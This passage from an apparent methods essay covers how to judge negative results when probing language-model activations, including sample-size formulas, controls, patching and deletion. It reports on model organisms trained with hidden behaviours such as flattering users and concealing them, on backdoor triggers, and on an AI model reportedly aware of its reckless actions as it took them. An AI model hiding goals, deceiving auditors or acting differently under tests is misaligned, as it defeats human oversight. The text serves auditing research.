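Probing later tokens creates another problem, because the probe may detect the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidate answers. At the end of the prompt, a probe identified the final answer 17.8 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for guessing. The probe was still at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, but reached 39.3 percent four tokens before and 85.7 percent one token before.

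Han and colleagues then probed the token just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, before it had named the right one. The probes identified the upcoming candidate 96.6 percent of the time, but the final answer only 22.1 percent of the time. In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the activation before one such mention with the activation from before another candidate. The model then named the other candidate 70 percent of the time, but its final answer almost never changed. The probes' high score just before the answer may therefore largely reflect the next word, so it is weak evidence that the model had settled on the answer any earlier.

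This pattern didn't hold everywhere. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, using an attention probe over all the reasoning so far. The probe predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next option mentioned, and its accuracy on the final answer was well above the baseline even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The model, task, probe and positions all differed from the first experiment, so we can't tell which made the difference, but the result agrees with what Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions.

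How far ahead activations carry information also seems to depend on the task when many sites are summarised together. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed whole blocks of layers and tokens into single codes, then measured how much the codes for one block reveal about another. The activations held information about distant tokens when the task required it, and otherwise mostly about the next token. The next token depended most on late layers and recent tokens, though earlier layers and tokens still helped. This method covers many more sites than a single-token probe, but compression discards detail, so a weak link between two codes can't show that a particular concept is absent.

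Probes that read a long stretch of text can also fail to train. Han and colleagues tried the attention probe on the logic puzzles, again to predict the next candidate mentioned. In Qwen3-8B its training loss stayed between 1.80 and 1.91, no better than the roughly 1.79 from uniform guessing. Simpler probes, however, had read this kind of signal almost perfectly in Qwen3.5-4B. They reported no accuracy for the failed probe, because a probe that can't learn its own training examples provides no evidence that the information is missing.

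## Would the probes have found the concept if it were there?

Every probing study has a detection limit, the weakest signal it would reliably have found. If the concept's signal is weaker than that, the probes will usually find nothing even if the model represents the concept. Researchers can calculate part of this limit from the number of examples and sites, and measure the rest by searching for something they know is there.

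### How many test examples a search needs

Suppose a concept lets a probe reach 55 percent accuracy at one site, where guessing gives 50 percent. With 100 test examples, the probe would get about 55 right, but someone guessing at random does at least that well 18 percent of the time. The usual plan is to allow a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and aim for 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting a signal that is really there. If the probe's true accuracy is p, this takes about

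n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

test examples. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 are the distances, in standard deviations, that go with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power. An accuracy of 55 percent takes about 620 examples, 60 percent takes about 150, and 52 percent takes about 3,900.

These numbers are for a single test. Searching 32 layers at 10 token positions takes 320 tests, so it needs a stricter threshold to limit false positives. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each site has to pass at 0.016 percent. This raises the 1.645 in the formula to 3.60 and the number of examples needed from 620 to about 2,000. With only 620 examples, the wide search would find the 55 percent site 13 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a test of that site alone.

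The table shows the lowest true accuracy that each search would detect with 80 percent power.

| Test examples | One site | 320 sites, with Bonferroni's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 72% |
| 400 | 56% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 53% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 52% |

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when sites carry overlapping information, as neighbouring layers do. A researcher can instead shuffle the labels, rerun the whole search, record the highest score at any site, and repeat this a few hundred times. The threshold is the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled searches exceed.

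A looser correction than Bonferroni's limits the share of false alarms among the tests that pass, instead of the chance of any false alarm. Hai and Li compared the two on probes for gender, race, religion and age in six models, using texts in which a varying share contained a word such as "woman" or "elderly." Of 216 tests, 162 passed without correction, 159 with the looser correction and 109 with Bonferroni's. The texts contained these words by design, so most of the results that Bonferroni's correction removed were real. The looser correction is the more cautious choice for a claim of absence, because it misses fewer real results.

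If the baseline is another predictor, such as one that sees only the words, researchers should score both on the same test examples. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the examples where the two predictors disagree. If the probe is 5 points better, detecting the difference takes about 490 examples when the two disagree on 20 percent of them, and about 1,240 when they disagree on half. In one of the paper's comparisons, 1,024 test examples were too few to show that BERT predicts verb tense better than an older kind of word vector, but 4,096 were enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar formula for comparing two language models on the same questions.

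All of these formulas assume independent test examples. Hai and Li ran their pipeline on pure noise to check its false-alarm rate. When they treated five reshuffles of the same data as five independent experiments, the rate was 22 to 37 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. Even a single cross-validated score varied 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as the formula predicts, so they widened its standard error by a factor of 1.4. A standard error that is too small also makes a negative result look more conclusive than it is.

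### Choosing the layer first

A researcher can avoid correcting for having tested many layers by choosing one layer on some examples and testing only that layer on others. Acharya and colleagues split their words into three groups and, for each test group, used the layer that did best on the other two. Picking the best layer on the test data itself would have raised the score by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The inflation can be larger when there is no signal. If 32 independent layers were each tested on 400 examples, the highest score would be about 55 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance for a single layer.

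Picking the best site on some of the data and testing only that site on the rest can miss a weak signal. Suppose a probe can reach 55 percent accuracy at one of 320 sites but does no better than guessing at the others, and 1,240 examples are available. A researcher who uses half the examples to pick a site and half to test it will pick the right site only about 35 percent of the time and detect the signal about 28 percent of the time. Testing every site on all 1,240 examples with a Bonferroni correction detects it 47 percent of the time. Both methods do better if several neighbouring sites contain the signal.

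### Enough examples to train on

A probe also needs enough training examples to learn the concept, and a large test set can't make up for a lack of them. Early in their project, Acharya and colleagues probed Qwen3-8B for the most frequent letter in a word, using a pool of about 100 words that left about 26 for training in each split. On new words the probe scored 0.358, against 0.309 for always giving the most common answer, which looks close to a negative result. With a pool of 6,000 words, it scored 0.845 against 0.256. The two runs also differed in the number of examples and in which layers were probed, so the size of the pool may not explain the whole change.

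The small pool could also mislead by inflating scores. When the same words appeared in the training and test data, the probe scored a perfect 1.000 because it had memorised them.

Zhu and colleagues propose calculating the number of training examples from a theorem that bounds how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best possible one. For a probe that reads 4,096 numbers, they get about 40,000 examples to keep the shortfall under 5 points. But they count the possible probes by multiplying the number of values one weight can take (2^32) by the number of weights, when they should raise it to that power. With the right count, the theorem gives about 73 million examples, far more than probes need in practice.

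A more practical check is to train on increasingly large subsets of the data and plot the scores. If the score is still rising at the full size, the probe hasn't reached its limit, and a low score might improve with more data. Hai and Li found that, in simulated data, trained probes needed the concept to appear in 2 to 2.5 times as large a share of texts as an ideal probe would. Since the required sample grows with the inverse square of that share, this suggests a trained probe needs about 4 to 6 times as many examples.

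### Reporting a bound instead of "not significant"

If a probe gets 51 percent right on 400 test examples, the result is not significant. This doesn't tell readers whether the study could have missed an accuracy of 53 percent or one of 60. An upper confidence bound does:

upper bound = 0.51 + 1.645 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 400) ≈ 0.55

The study has ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, accuracies above 55 percent. The same 51 percent accuracy would give a bound of 59 percent with 100 examples and 51.8 percent with 10,000. The result with 10,000 examples would be statistically significant, but it would limit the signal far more tightly than the other two, which are not significant.

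For a search over many sites, the upper bound is the highest of the individual sites' bounds. It needs no correction for the number of sites, because it can be too low only if the bound at the truly best site is too low, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. Searching more sites still tends to raise the bound, because the highest score expected by chance goes up. If 320 independent sites contain no information about the concept and the study has 400 test examples, the best site will score about 57 percent by chance, so the bound for the whole search will be about 61 percent.

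An equivalence test gives a yes-or-no answer to this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none, since a small enough evaluation can't detect anything. The researcher must choose in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the real one is smaller. For a probe where chance is 50 percent and the margin is 5 points, this takes two one-sided tests, one to reject an accuracy of 55 percent or more and one to reject 45 percent or less. The lower limit matters because a probe far below chance has also found information. The probe passes both tests when the 90 percent confidence interval for its accuracy lies entirely between 45 and 55 percent.

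An observed accuracy of 51 percent on 400 examples gives an interval of 46.9 to 55.1 percent, so the test narrowly fails. With the same accuracy on 1,000 examples, the interval is 48.4 to 53.6 percent and the test passes. If the true accuracy is exactly 50 percent, the test needs about 860 examples to have an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 5,400 with a margin of 2.

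The margin is the weak point of the method, because a researcher can make almost any result pass by choosing a wide one. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses an equivalence test to ask whether small neural networks read more than linear probes across ten models. Its margin is 0.03, twice the difference between layers that the study already treats as negligible. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin and reports the tightest one that the data support, which for an AUC is

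(AUC − 0.5) + 1.645 × standard error

With more than 11,000 trials, an ordinary significance test would have flagged effects far too small to matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a margin taken from the data only rules out effects larger than that margin and doesn't show equivalence. One of its comparisons ruled out only effects above 0.43 standard deviations, so the paper calls that result inconclusive.

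### Searching for something known to be there

These calculations assume that the rest of the study works, so they don't detect a bug that reads the wrong token or a probe that fails to train. A positive control, a concept known to be present and searched for with the same procedure, can reveal both. Acharya and colleagues' results contain a natural one. Probes for word length did no better than the baseline, but probes of the same kind at the same word tokens read the word's last letter in all 16 models, so the tokens and the training procedure were sound.

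But that control was strong, and detecting a margin of 0.3 doesn't show that the study would have detected one of 0.03. A useful control is about as strong and as frequent as the concept being tested.

Hai and Li show how much frequency matters. When every text contained a marker, their probes reached an AUC of 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When 30 percent did, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. If the probe separates marked texts perfectly and the others carry no information about the label, the best possible AUC when a share α of texts is marked is

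AUC = 0.5 + α(2 − α) / 2

This gives 0.755 for 30 percent and 0.549 for 5 percent. With 300 test texts, 0.549 is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. A control in which every text contains the concept therefore doesn't show whether the study would find a concept present in 5 percent of texts. A nonlinear probe wouldn't help, because the formula limits any classifier.

A perfect AUC also does not indicate how strong the control's signal is. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, the two classes were 8.3 standard deviations apart in template sentences and 2.8 apart after a language model paraphrased them, but the AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.984. A control that used the template sentences would therefore have a signal about three times as strong as in more natural text.

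Researchers can control a signal's strength directly by adding it to the activations. They shift the activations of the positive examples by a known amount along a chosen direction, then rerun the whole search. If the classes are otherwise identical and the values along that direction follow a bell curve, the best possible accuracy is 55 percent for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation and 69 percent for a shift of one standard deviation. The smallest shift that the search reliably finds is its detection limit for that kind of signal.

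*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) checked a negative result about networks saved at different points in training by rerunning its entire analysis with an artificial signal at five strengths and with none. Detection became reliable at 0.710, nearly eight times the 0.092 measured in the real data. The paper draws no conclusion about weaker signals.

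*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) used planted signals on two image classifiers to compare tests of whether extra internal features help a probe beyond what the model's outputs already provide. One test never gave a false alarm, but it missed a weak planted signal in all 20 trials on each model. A second test found the same signal in 11 of 20 trials on one model and 10 of 20 on the other, with at most one false alarm in 20. A third found it in 16 of 20 trials on the first model, but it also gave 11 false alarms in 20 trials on pure noise. Judging a test therefore requires both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

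The order of work matters too, because a researcher who already has a negative result may be tempted to stop at the first control that works. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fixed in advance what its measurement had to return for planted signals, and checked that it did so on the real model before looking at the quantity of interest.

### Models trained to have a secret habit

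A planted vector tests whether the probes work, but not whether a model's own representation of a concept is readable. Researchers can test that for triggers by using models with a planted backdoor. They also train models to have a habit or keep a secret. All of these models are called model organisms.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI agent questioned each model, with or without additional tools, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and the researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

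With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or alter activations helped only on some models. For example, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs on a model with a hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

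Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2 percent for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession. These figures are for open-ended investigations. A probe has an easier task because its labels specify the target, so its detection rate could be much higher.

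Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the effect of the training method from the strength of the habit. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as steering conversations about food toward Italian dishes, and adjusted the training so that versions with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

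The oracles identified the habit 41.1 percent of the time in models trained directly and 16.3 percent of the time in models that learned it by imitating another model's replies. Among models that imitated a teacher trained by preference comparisons, the rate was 5.6 percent. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so the gaps aren't just noise between training runs.

The choice of control therefore changes how strongly an empty search counts against a habit being present. Suppose a researcher thinks a habit is as likely to be present as absent, and the method gives no false alarms. After an empty search, the probability that the habit is present falls from 50 to 37 percent if the detection rate is 41.1 percent, but only to 46 percent if it is 16.3 percent. Since nobody knows which training method best resembles how real models acquire habits, it is safer to use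 several and rely on the lowest detection rate.

Even several model organisms may not be enough. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that few earlier projects checked whether training had left the activations looking natural. Narrow training on one habit may leave unusually clear traces of it in the model. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool's success on implanted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

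### When the real concept has a different form

A control with a planted signal shows only that the probes can find similar signals. If a linear probe finds a single planted direction, the search could still miss a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly, even if the signal is strong. Finding a signal planted at one token doesn't show that the study would find a concept whose parts are at two different tokens, such as whether two bits differ. Researchers can plant signals of these forms too, but not of forms that no one has thought of.

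A control can also miss errors in the real concept's labels, because it has its own labels. If a third of the concept's labels are wrong, a probe that reads the concept perfectly will score only 67 percent against them, while a control with clean labels would still pass. Flipping a third of the control's labels at random would show how much such errors raise the detection limit, though real labelling errors are seldom random.

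### The baseline decides which layers count as negative

Whether a result is negative depends on what the researcher compares it with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for the number of tests, the standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that interpretability needs a similar check and proposes running the same interpretability analysis on networks with random weights.

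The paper trained probes on every layer of BERT and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Its test statistic is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

To get a p-value below 0.05, the trained network has to beat at least 96 of the 100 random ones. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none passed this test. The sentiment layers therefore count as negative only because the baseline is random networks rather than guessing. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

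The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, as the paper points out. A random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors belong to nouns, and much of this information survives the random layers that follow. Where a layer's probe did not beat the probes on random networks, the study found no evidence that training made the concept easier to read at that layer, but the concept may still be readable there.

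The random baseline can also keep part of the trained model. In a test on where places are located, the paper kept the trained word embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomised only the layers above them. Probes explained about 45 percent of the variation in coordinates at the embeddings and about 38 percent after the random layers. By the end of the model, probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the embeddings and clearly better than those on the random layers. This baseline isolates what the later layers add, so a negative result against it would not be evidence about what the embeddings contain.

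The number of random networks also limits what the probes can detect. With 100 of them, p can't fall below about 0.01. Searching 320 sites with Bonferroni's correction requires a p of about 0.00016 or less, which takes at least 6,399 random networks. With fewer, every site comes out negative however strong the signal. An alternative that needs fewer networks is to compare the trained network's highest score over all sites with the highest score of each random network. This is a single test, so 20 random networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05, but the result doesn't show which layers hold the concept.

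## When may a negative result be extended to places that were not probed?

A researcher who has probed some sites for a concept and not found it can make a broader claim by probing more sites, or by arguing that the remaining sites can't hold the concept. People usually argue that any concept the model uses must reach the last token, that swapping or deleting activations would reveal it, or that several methods agree. Each of these arguments justifies some extension, but usually a smaller one than people claim.

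### Everything the model uses must reach the last token

A transformer computes its scores for the next token from a single vector, the final activation at the last position. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* expresses what follows from this as an inequality. If Z is the concept, R the final activation, S the scores of the possible answers and Ẑ the answer with the highest score, then

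H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows R. The final activation reveals at least as much about the concept as the scores do, and the scores at least as much as the answer. The difference can be large, because a model may always choose the same answer while the score of another answer identifies Z exactly.

A concept that influences the next token has to change the final activation at the last position, wherever the model formed it. So a thorough search at that position would seem to cover every concept in use, without a search of the other positions.

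The weak point is that only the concept's consequences may reach the last position. Suppose a model refuses requests that it recognises as harmful or as part of a safety test, and that half the prompts are harmful and half, independently, are tests. If only the decision whether to refuse reaches the last position, the best possible probe for "this is a test" scores 75 percent there. In Jayabahu's game, the model tells an ally a secret bit and tells a rival the opposite. The listener's role affects every answer, but each answer is as common with rivals as with allies. If only the answer reached the last position, a probe for the role would score 50 percent, no better than chance.

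In practice, information beyond the answer often reaches a token position. Jayabahu's probes trained on both kinds of conversation could read the true bit perfectly there from layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B onward, but the prompt stated the bit. When the model had to infer it, the same kind of probe stayed at chance through layer 16.

The argument also covers only the next token, and a model can leave information at an earlier token until it needs it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright," and had them write the second. They trained linear probes to predict the second line's final word. The probes did far better at the end of the first line than at the opening tokens of the second, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. Probing only the latest token at the start of the second line could therefore miss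 a concept that the model uses a few words later. Extending the argument to a whole reply requires probing the last position at every step.

The same structure does allow a test of influence that takes little compute. If two prompts differ only in the concept, and the model gives every possible next token the same probability after both, the concept has no effect on the next token, wherever the model represents it.

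### Swapping whole activations

Swapping whole activations can show whether a site matters without anyone knowing the concept's direction. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in the concept and copies the activation at one site from the first run, the donor, into the second. If m measures the behaviour, for example as the probability of a certain answer, then

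effect = (m after the swap − m before it) / (m in the donor run − m before it)

If the probability is 10 percent before the swap, 90 percent in the donor run and 50 percent after the swap, the effect is 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the effect can also fall below 0 or above 1, because a swap can push the model the other way or overshoot.

Ma and Rui swapped activations between first lines with different rhymes and counted how often the second line took the donor's rhyme. When they replaced the activations at every layer at the last word of the first line, the second line took the donor's rhyme 85 percent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, 76 percent in Qwen3-32B and 75 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. At the line break, the next position they tested, the figures were 67, 1 and 2 percent. Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma seems to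 have used it from there.

This is good evidence that the other two models don't rely on the line break, because the swap covered every layer at that position, it didn't assume a linear code, and the same procedure worked at the last word. But the 100 completions per model came from only five pairs of lines. The reported 95 percent interval for Qwen3-32B, 0 to 5 percent, is probably too narrow because completions of the same line aren't independent.

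Swapping activations can only reveal information that differs between the donor run and the recipient run. When Han and colleagues swapped activations before two candidate answers, the model's final answer hardly ever changed. But both activations came from the same piece of reasoning, which led to one answer. If both contained that answer, swapping them would have left it in place. The result therefore doesn't show that the answer was absent from those activations.

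Swapping components one at a time can also miss what they carry together. Ma and Rui found that swapping any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect in Gemma-3-27B. Swapping the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word did almost nothing, but swapping the top five produced the donor's rhyme 46 percent of the time. Replacing the whole residual stream at the best single layer did so 63 percent of the time.

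Later layers can also undo a change. *Stories in Space* (2026) added a probe's direction to the activations at one layer, and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Probes on the following layers detected the change, but it faded within a few layers. When the researchers made the change across a range of layers, it lasted to the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that several circuits may implement the same behaviour, in which case disabling one has little effect.

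### Why deleting one direction proves little

*Refit the Probe* shows that a concept usually remains readable after researchers delete only the direction that a probe found. Many researchers conclude that the model doesn't use the concept if its accuracy hardly changes after this deletion, but that doesn't follow.

Suppose a model's activation stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the model uses the second number, its behaviour doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it doesn't need y. If it uses the first, its accuracy collapses even though y is still in the activation.

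*Refit the Probe* deleted the probe's direction from small networks of five designs, including transformers, then trained a new probe on what was left. Each network had learned one of three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, tracking a sequence of permutations, or counting unclosed brackets. In a transformer on the bracket task, both the original and new probes had an accuracy of 1.000. In a Mamba network (a state-space model) on the odd-or-even task, accuracy was 0.987 for the original probe and 0.988 for the new one. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 trained networks.

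To remove more of the concept, the study deleted a direction, trained a new probe, deleted that probe's direction, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or it had deleted 100 of the 128 directions. As a control, it deleted the same number of random directions. The study expresses the loss as a share of the network's accuracy above chance.

| Deletion, on the odd-or-even and permutation tasks | Loss of task accuracy |
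|---|---|
| One probe direction | 0 to 4.9% |
| All the directions found by repeated probing, in nine of ten combinations of network and task | 78 to 98% |
| The same number of random directions | 0 to 3.9% |

Deleting one direction made the concept look unimportant, but deleting the full set removed most of the accuracy. The result was similar in two larger pretrained models fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task. Accuracy fell by 71 percent in Pythia-160M and 89 percent in Mamba-130M, compared with less than 3 percent when random directions were deleted. The deletion was often incomplete in these models, so a fuller one might have reduced accuracy further.

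In one small Mamba network, by contrast, a new probe scored 0.514 after 23 deletions, where guessing gives 0.5, but the network still solved the task. This is much better evidence that a model can do without a concept at one layer, because the new probe's near-chance score shows that the deletions removed the linear signal. The network could still have used a nonlinear form of the concept, which the study's method can't remove.

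A negative result at the layer where a probe is most accurate does not necessarily hold at other layers. On the bracket task, Mamba-130M's probe was most accurate at layer 23, where deleting its direction lowered task accuracy by 0.7 points. The same deletion at layer 19 lowered it by 46.3 points. In Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deletion reduced task accuracy most at layer 7. Because these tests deleted single directions, they show how fragile each layer is to that change, not where the model needs the concept. Still, a researcher who tested only layer 23 in Mamba would have seen almost no effect.

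Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, report an apparently opposite result. Probes could read nesting depth from their two-layer transformers, which predicted closing brackets. Deleting the directions for nesting depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match cut accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 points, while blocking a random attention link cut it by 1.4.

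These models clearly depend on that link, but the deletion is weaker evidence that they don't use depth. By the standard of *Refit the Probe*, a researcher would first have to train a new probe and confirm that depth was no longer readable. In separate interventions, Sharma and colleagues also found that the directions for depth and distance help determine where attention goes. Their deletions support the narrower claim that the model can predict brackets without those particular directions.

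### When several methods agree

Agreement between methods is useful if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a concept has a 50 percent chance of being present, two methods each miss it 30 percent of the time when it is present, and neither gives false alarms. If their misses are independent, two negative results lower the probability that the concept is present to about 8 percent. If they always miss the same cases, the second result adds nothing, and the probability stays at about 23 percent, where the first result left it.

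Methods that look different can share an assumption, such as linearity. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested at which layers Gemma-2-2B's activations reveal the next item in a sequence. The logit lens, which reads activations through the model's output layer, found almost nothing until layer 19 of 26, while a small neural network detected the concept from layer 1. Across the concepts tested, a trained version of the lens detected them only 2 to 5 layers earlier than the logit lens, so the two linear methods would have agreed on a negative result at many layers. The neural network may have done some of the computation itself, but its success shows that the activations contained enough information to work out the answer.

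Repeated searches that share a flaw are not independent evidence either. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried 136 combinations of layer and probe settings on Gemma-4-31B, with three runs of each. None scored above 3.0 percent on the development data, about what guessing would give. All used the same method to identify the possible answers, and that method later turned out to be the main problem.

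Some methods that don't share an assumption disagree. In one experiment in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, none of eight models could tell whether researchers had altered their activations. But in both models where the study had calibrated the strength of the change, a linear probe on the same activations detected it well above chance. Asking a model about its own state is therefore a poor way to confirm a probe's negative result.

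Activation oracles can also miss what probes detect easily. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examined oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. At every layer tested, linear probes identified with more than 98 percent accuracy which of five hidden concepts researchers had trained into a model. But the same models appeared in the training and test data, so the probes may have recognised the model instead of its concept. A positive result from one method therefore deserves more weight than several negative ones, but only after checks for confounds like this.

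### An audit of published negative results

Ma and Rui report a negative result for ordinary text. They had three models continue 1,200 sequences from The Pile, a large collection of text. At every layer, they trained linear probes to predict the token (a word or word piece) that the model would write a given number of tokens later. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

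This negative result didn't extend to couplets. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes trained on 1,000 couplets predicted it far better than probes on ordinary text predicted a token at the same distance. The model and layers were the same, so the difference came from the inputs and the position the probe read.

The negative result for ordinary text also doesn't rule out planning. The scores are precise to about half a point because the test set had about 21,000 tokens. But a probe needs about 778 million weights to map Qwen3-32B's 5,120 activation values to scores for 151,936 tokens, and it was trained on only 1,000 sequences. More training data might have revealed a weak signal. The probes were also trained to predict the exact token, and a model could represent the topic of what it will write without having chosen the words.

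Sion preregistered his test and its criterion for success before seeing the final data, and the result was negative. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of small mazes and chose between two first moves. Sion tested whether a probe could tell, from the activation just before the model's answer, where the other route would have led. The probe had to pick the right place from six candidates in both mazes of a related pair, which guessing would achieve 2.8 percent of the time. It succeeded on 2.0 percent of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5 percent.

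He then looked for the cause on other data. The probe represented each candidate by the average embedding of its label and couldn't reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. When he represented candidates by the activations at the tokens where the model reads them, accuracy on single mazes rose as high as 82 percent. But only two places lay at the relevant depth, so a probe that identified the one on the chosen route could find the other by elimination. A control that used this elimination got 81.8 percent of pairs right, compared with 68.8 percent for the probe.

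Sion redesigned the mazes so that the unchosen route could change while the chosen move and the candidates stayed the same, so guessing would be right half the time. His first probe on these mazes failed a positive control. With more data and a layer chosen using that control, the probe identified a place on the chosen route with 88.6 percent accuracy among twelve candidates. For the unchosen route it scored 52.1 percent (95 percent interval 48.0 to 55.7). When he put the changing rules before the candidates' labels, that score rose to 70.3 percent. The negative result therefore doesn't extend even to the same mazes with their rules in another order.

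In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for a planned rhyme in Gemma-2-2B. They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and suppressing it changed both that word and the words leading up to it. The model completed a couplet about a carrot with "habit," and none of the features met both conditions.

The table sets these results beside the word-length result from Acharya and colleagues and a claim from a safety report.

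| Study | Layers | Positions | Inputs | Probe or method | Controls | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui, ordinary text | All, in three models | Throughout the text | 1,200 sequences | Linear, for the exact token eight ahead | Token frequencies; rhymes found with a similar probe | Look-ahead is not a general feature of activations |
| Sion, preregistered test | 17 of 62 stored vectors | Last prompt token | 293 pairs of mazes | Probe comparing activations with label embeddings | Four baselines; the model could solve the mazes | The probe did not beat its baselines |
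| Sion, redesigned test | One, chosen with a control | Last prompt token, compared with label tokens | 141 groups of mazes | Probe comparing activations with each other | Found two kinds of place on the chosen route | Unchosen route not detected |
| Acharya and colleagues, word length | 12 in each of 16 models | Word's tokens and end of sentence | About 800 neutral sentences | Linear | Facts about the word; last letter found at the same tokens | At the word's last token, length no more readable than the baseline |
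| Nainani and colleagues | MLP outputs at all 26 | Tokens before the rhyme | One couplet | Sparse autoencoder features and steering | The method found planning in code | No evidence of planning in this poem |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | None named in the claim | None named in the claim | Simulated scenarios and pilot use, among others | Interpretability tools with behavioural tests | None named in the claim | No evidence of dangerous goals |

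The studies differ most in their inputs. Nainani and colleagues covered every layer but tested only one couplet, which is little evidence of how often the model plans. Their method also read only MLP outputs, so it could have missed information carried by attention. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, attention heads moved the rhyme to the line break, and swapping MLP outputs there had no effect. Still, Ma and Rui swapped whole activations at the line break in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and found no effect. Their swaps would have included information from attention, so the result makes it more plausible that small Gemma models don't plan rhymes there.

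None of the preregistered work in the table comes with a causal test. Sion proposed one but didn't run it. Han and colleagues did specify a causal test in advance, which steered activations to see whether the answer changed. The test failed a check on the apparatus, so they called the result uninterpretable and drew no conclusion from it. They also swapped whole activations, but that experiment was exploratory. A negative result would be stronger if it combined a test fixed in advance with an intervention that works on a known concept.

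The claim in the last row is the broadest. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. According to the review, Anthropic argued that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals. The assessment combined simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. Anthropic also wrote that it didn't believe the model had dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion under the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals."

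A reader can't treat this as a probing result that covers every layer and prompt. The interpretability work is one of several sources of evidence, and how much it adds depends on how often the tools would have found such a goal if it existed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses of another model, Claude Mythos 5, indicated that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. That makes it more credible that such tools can detect awareness during an action, but it doesn't measure their chance of finding a goal that is inactive on the prompts tested.

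### A statement that claims only what the study covered

Suppose a team wants to know whether a 32-layer model registers that a short argument is logically valid when nobody asks about it. Every argument ends with its conclusion, so the team doesn't need to probe the tokens before that, which can't reveal whether the conclusion follows. It probes the conclusion's last word, the full stop and the average over the conclusion, at all 32 layers. With invented numbers, it could report the result like this:

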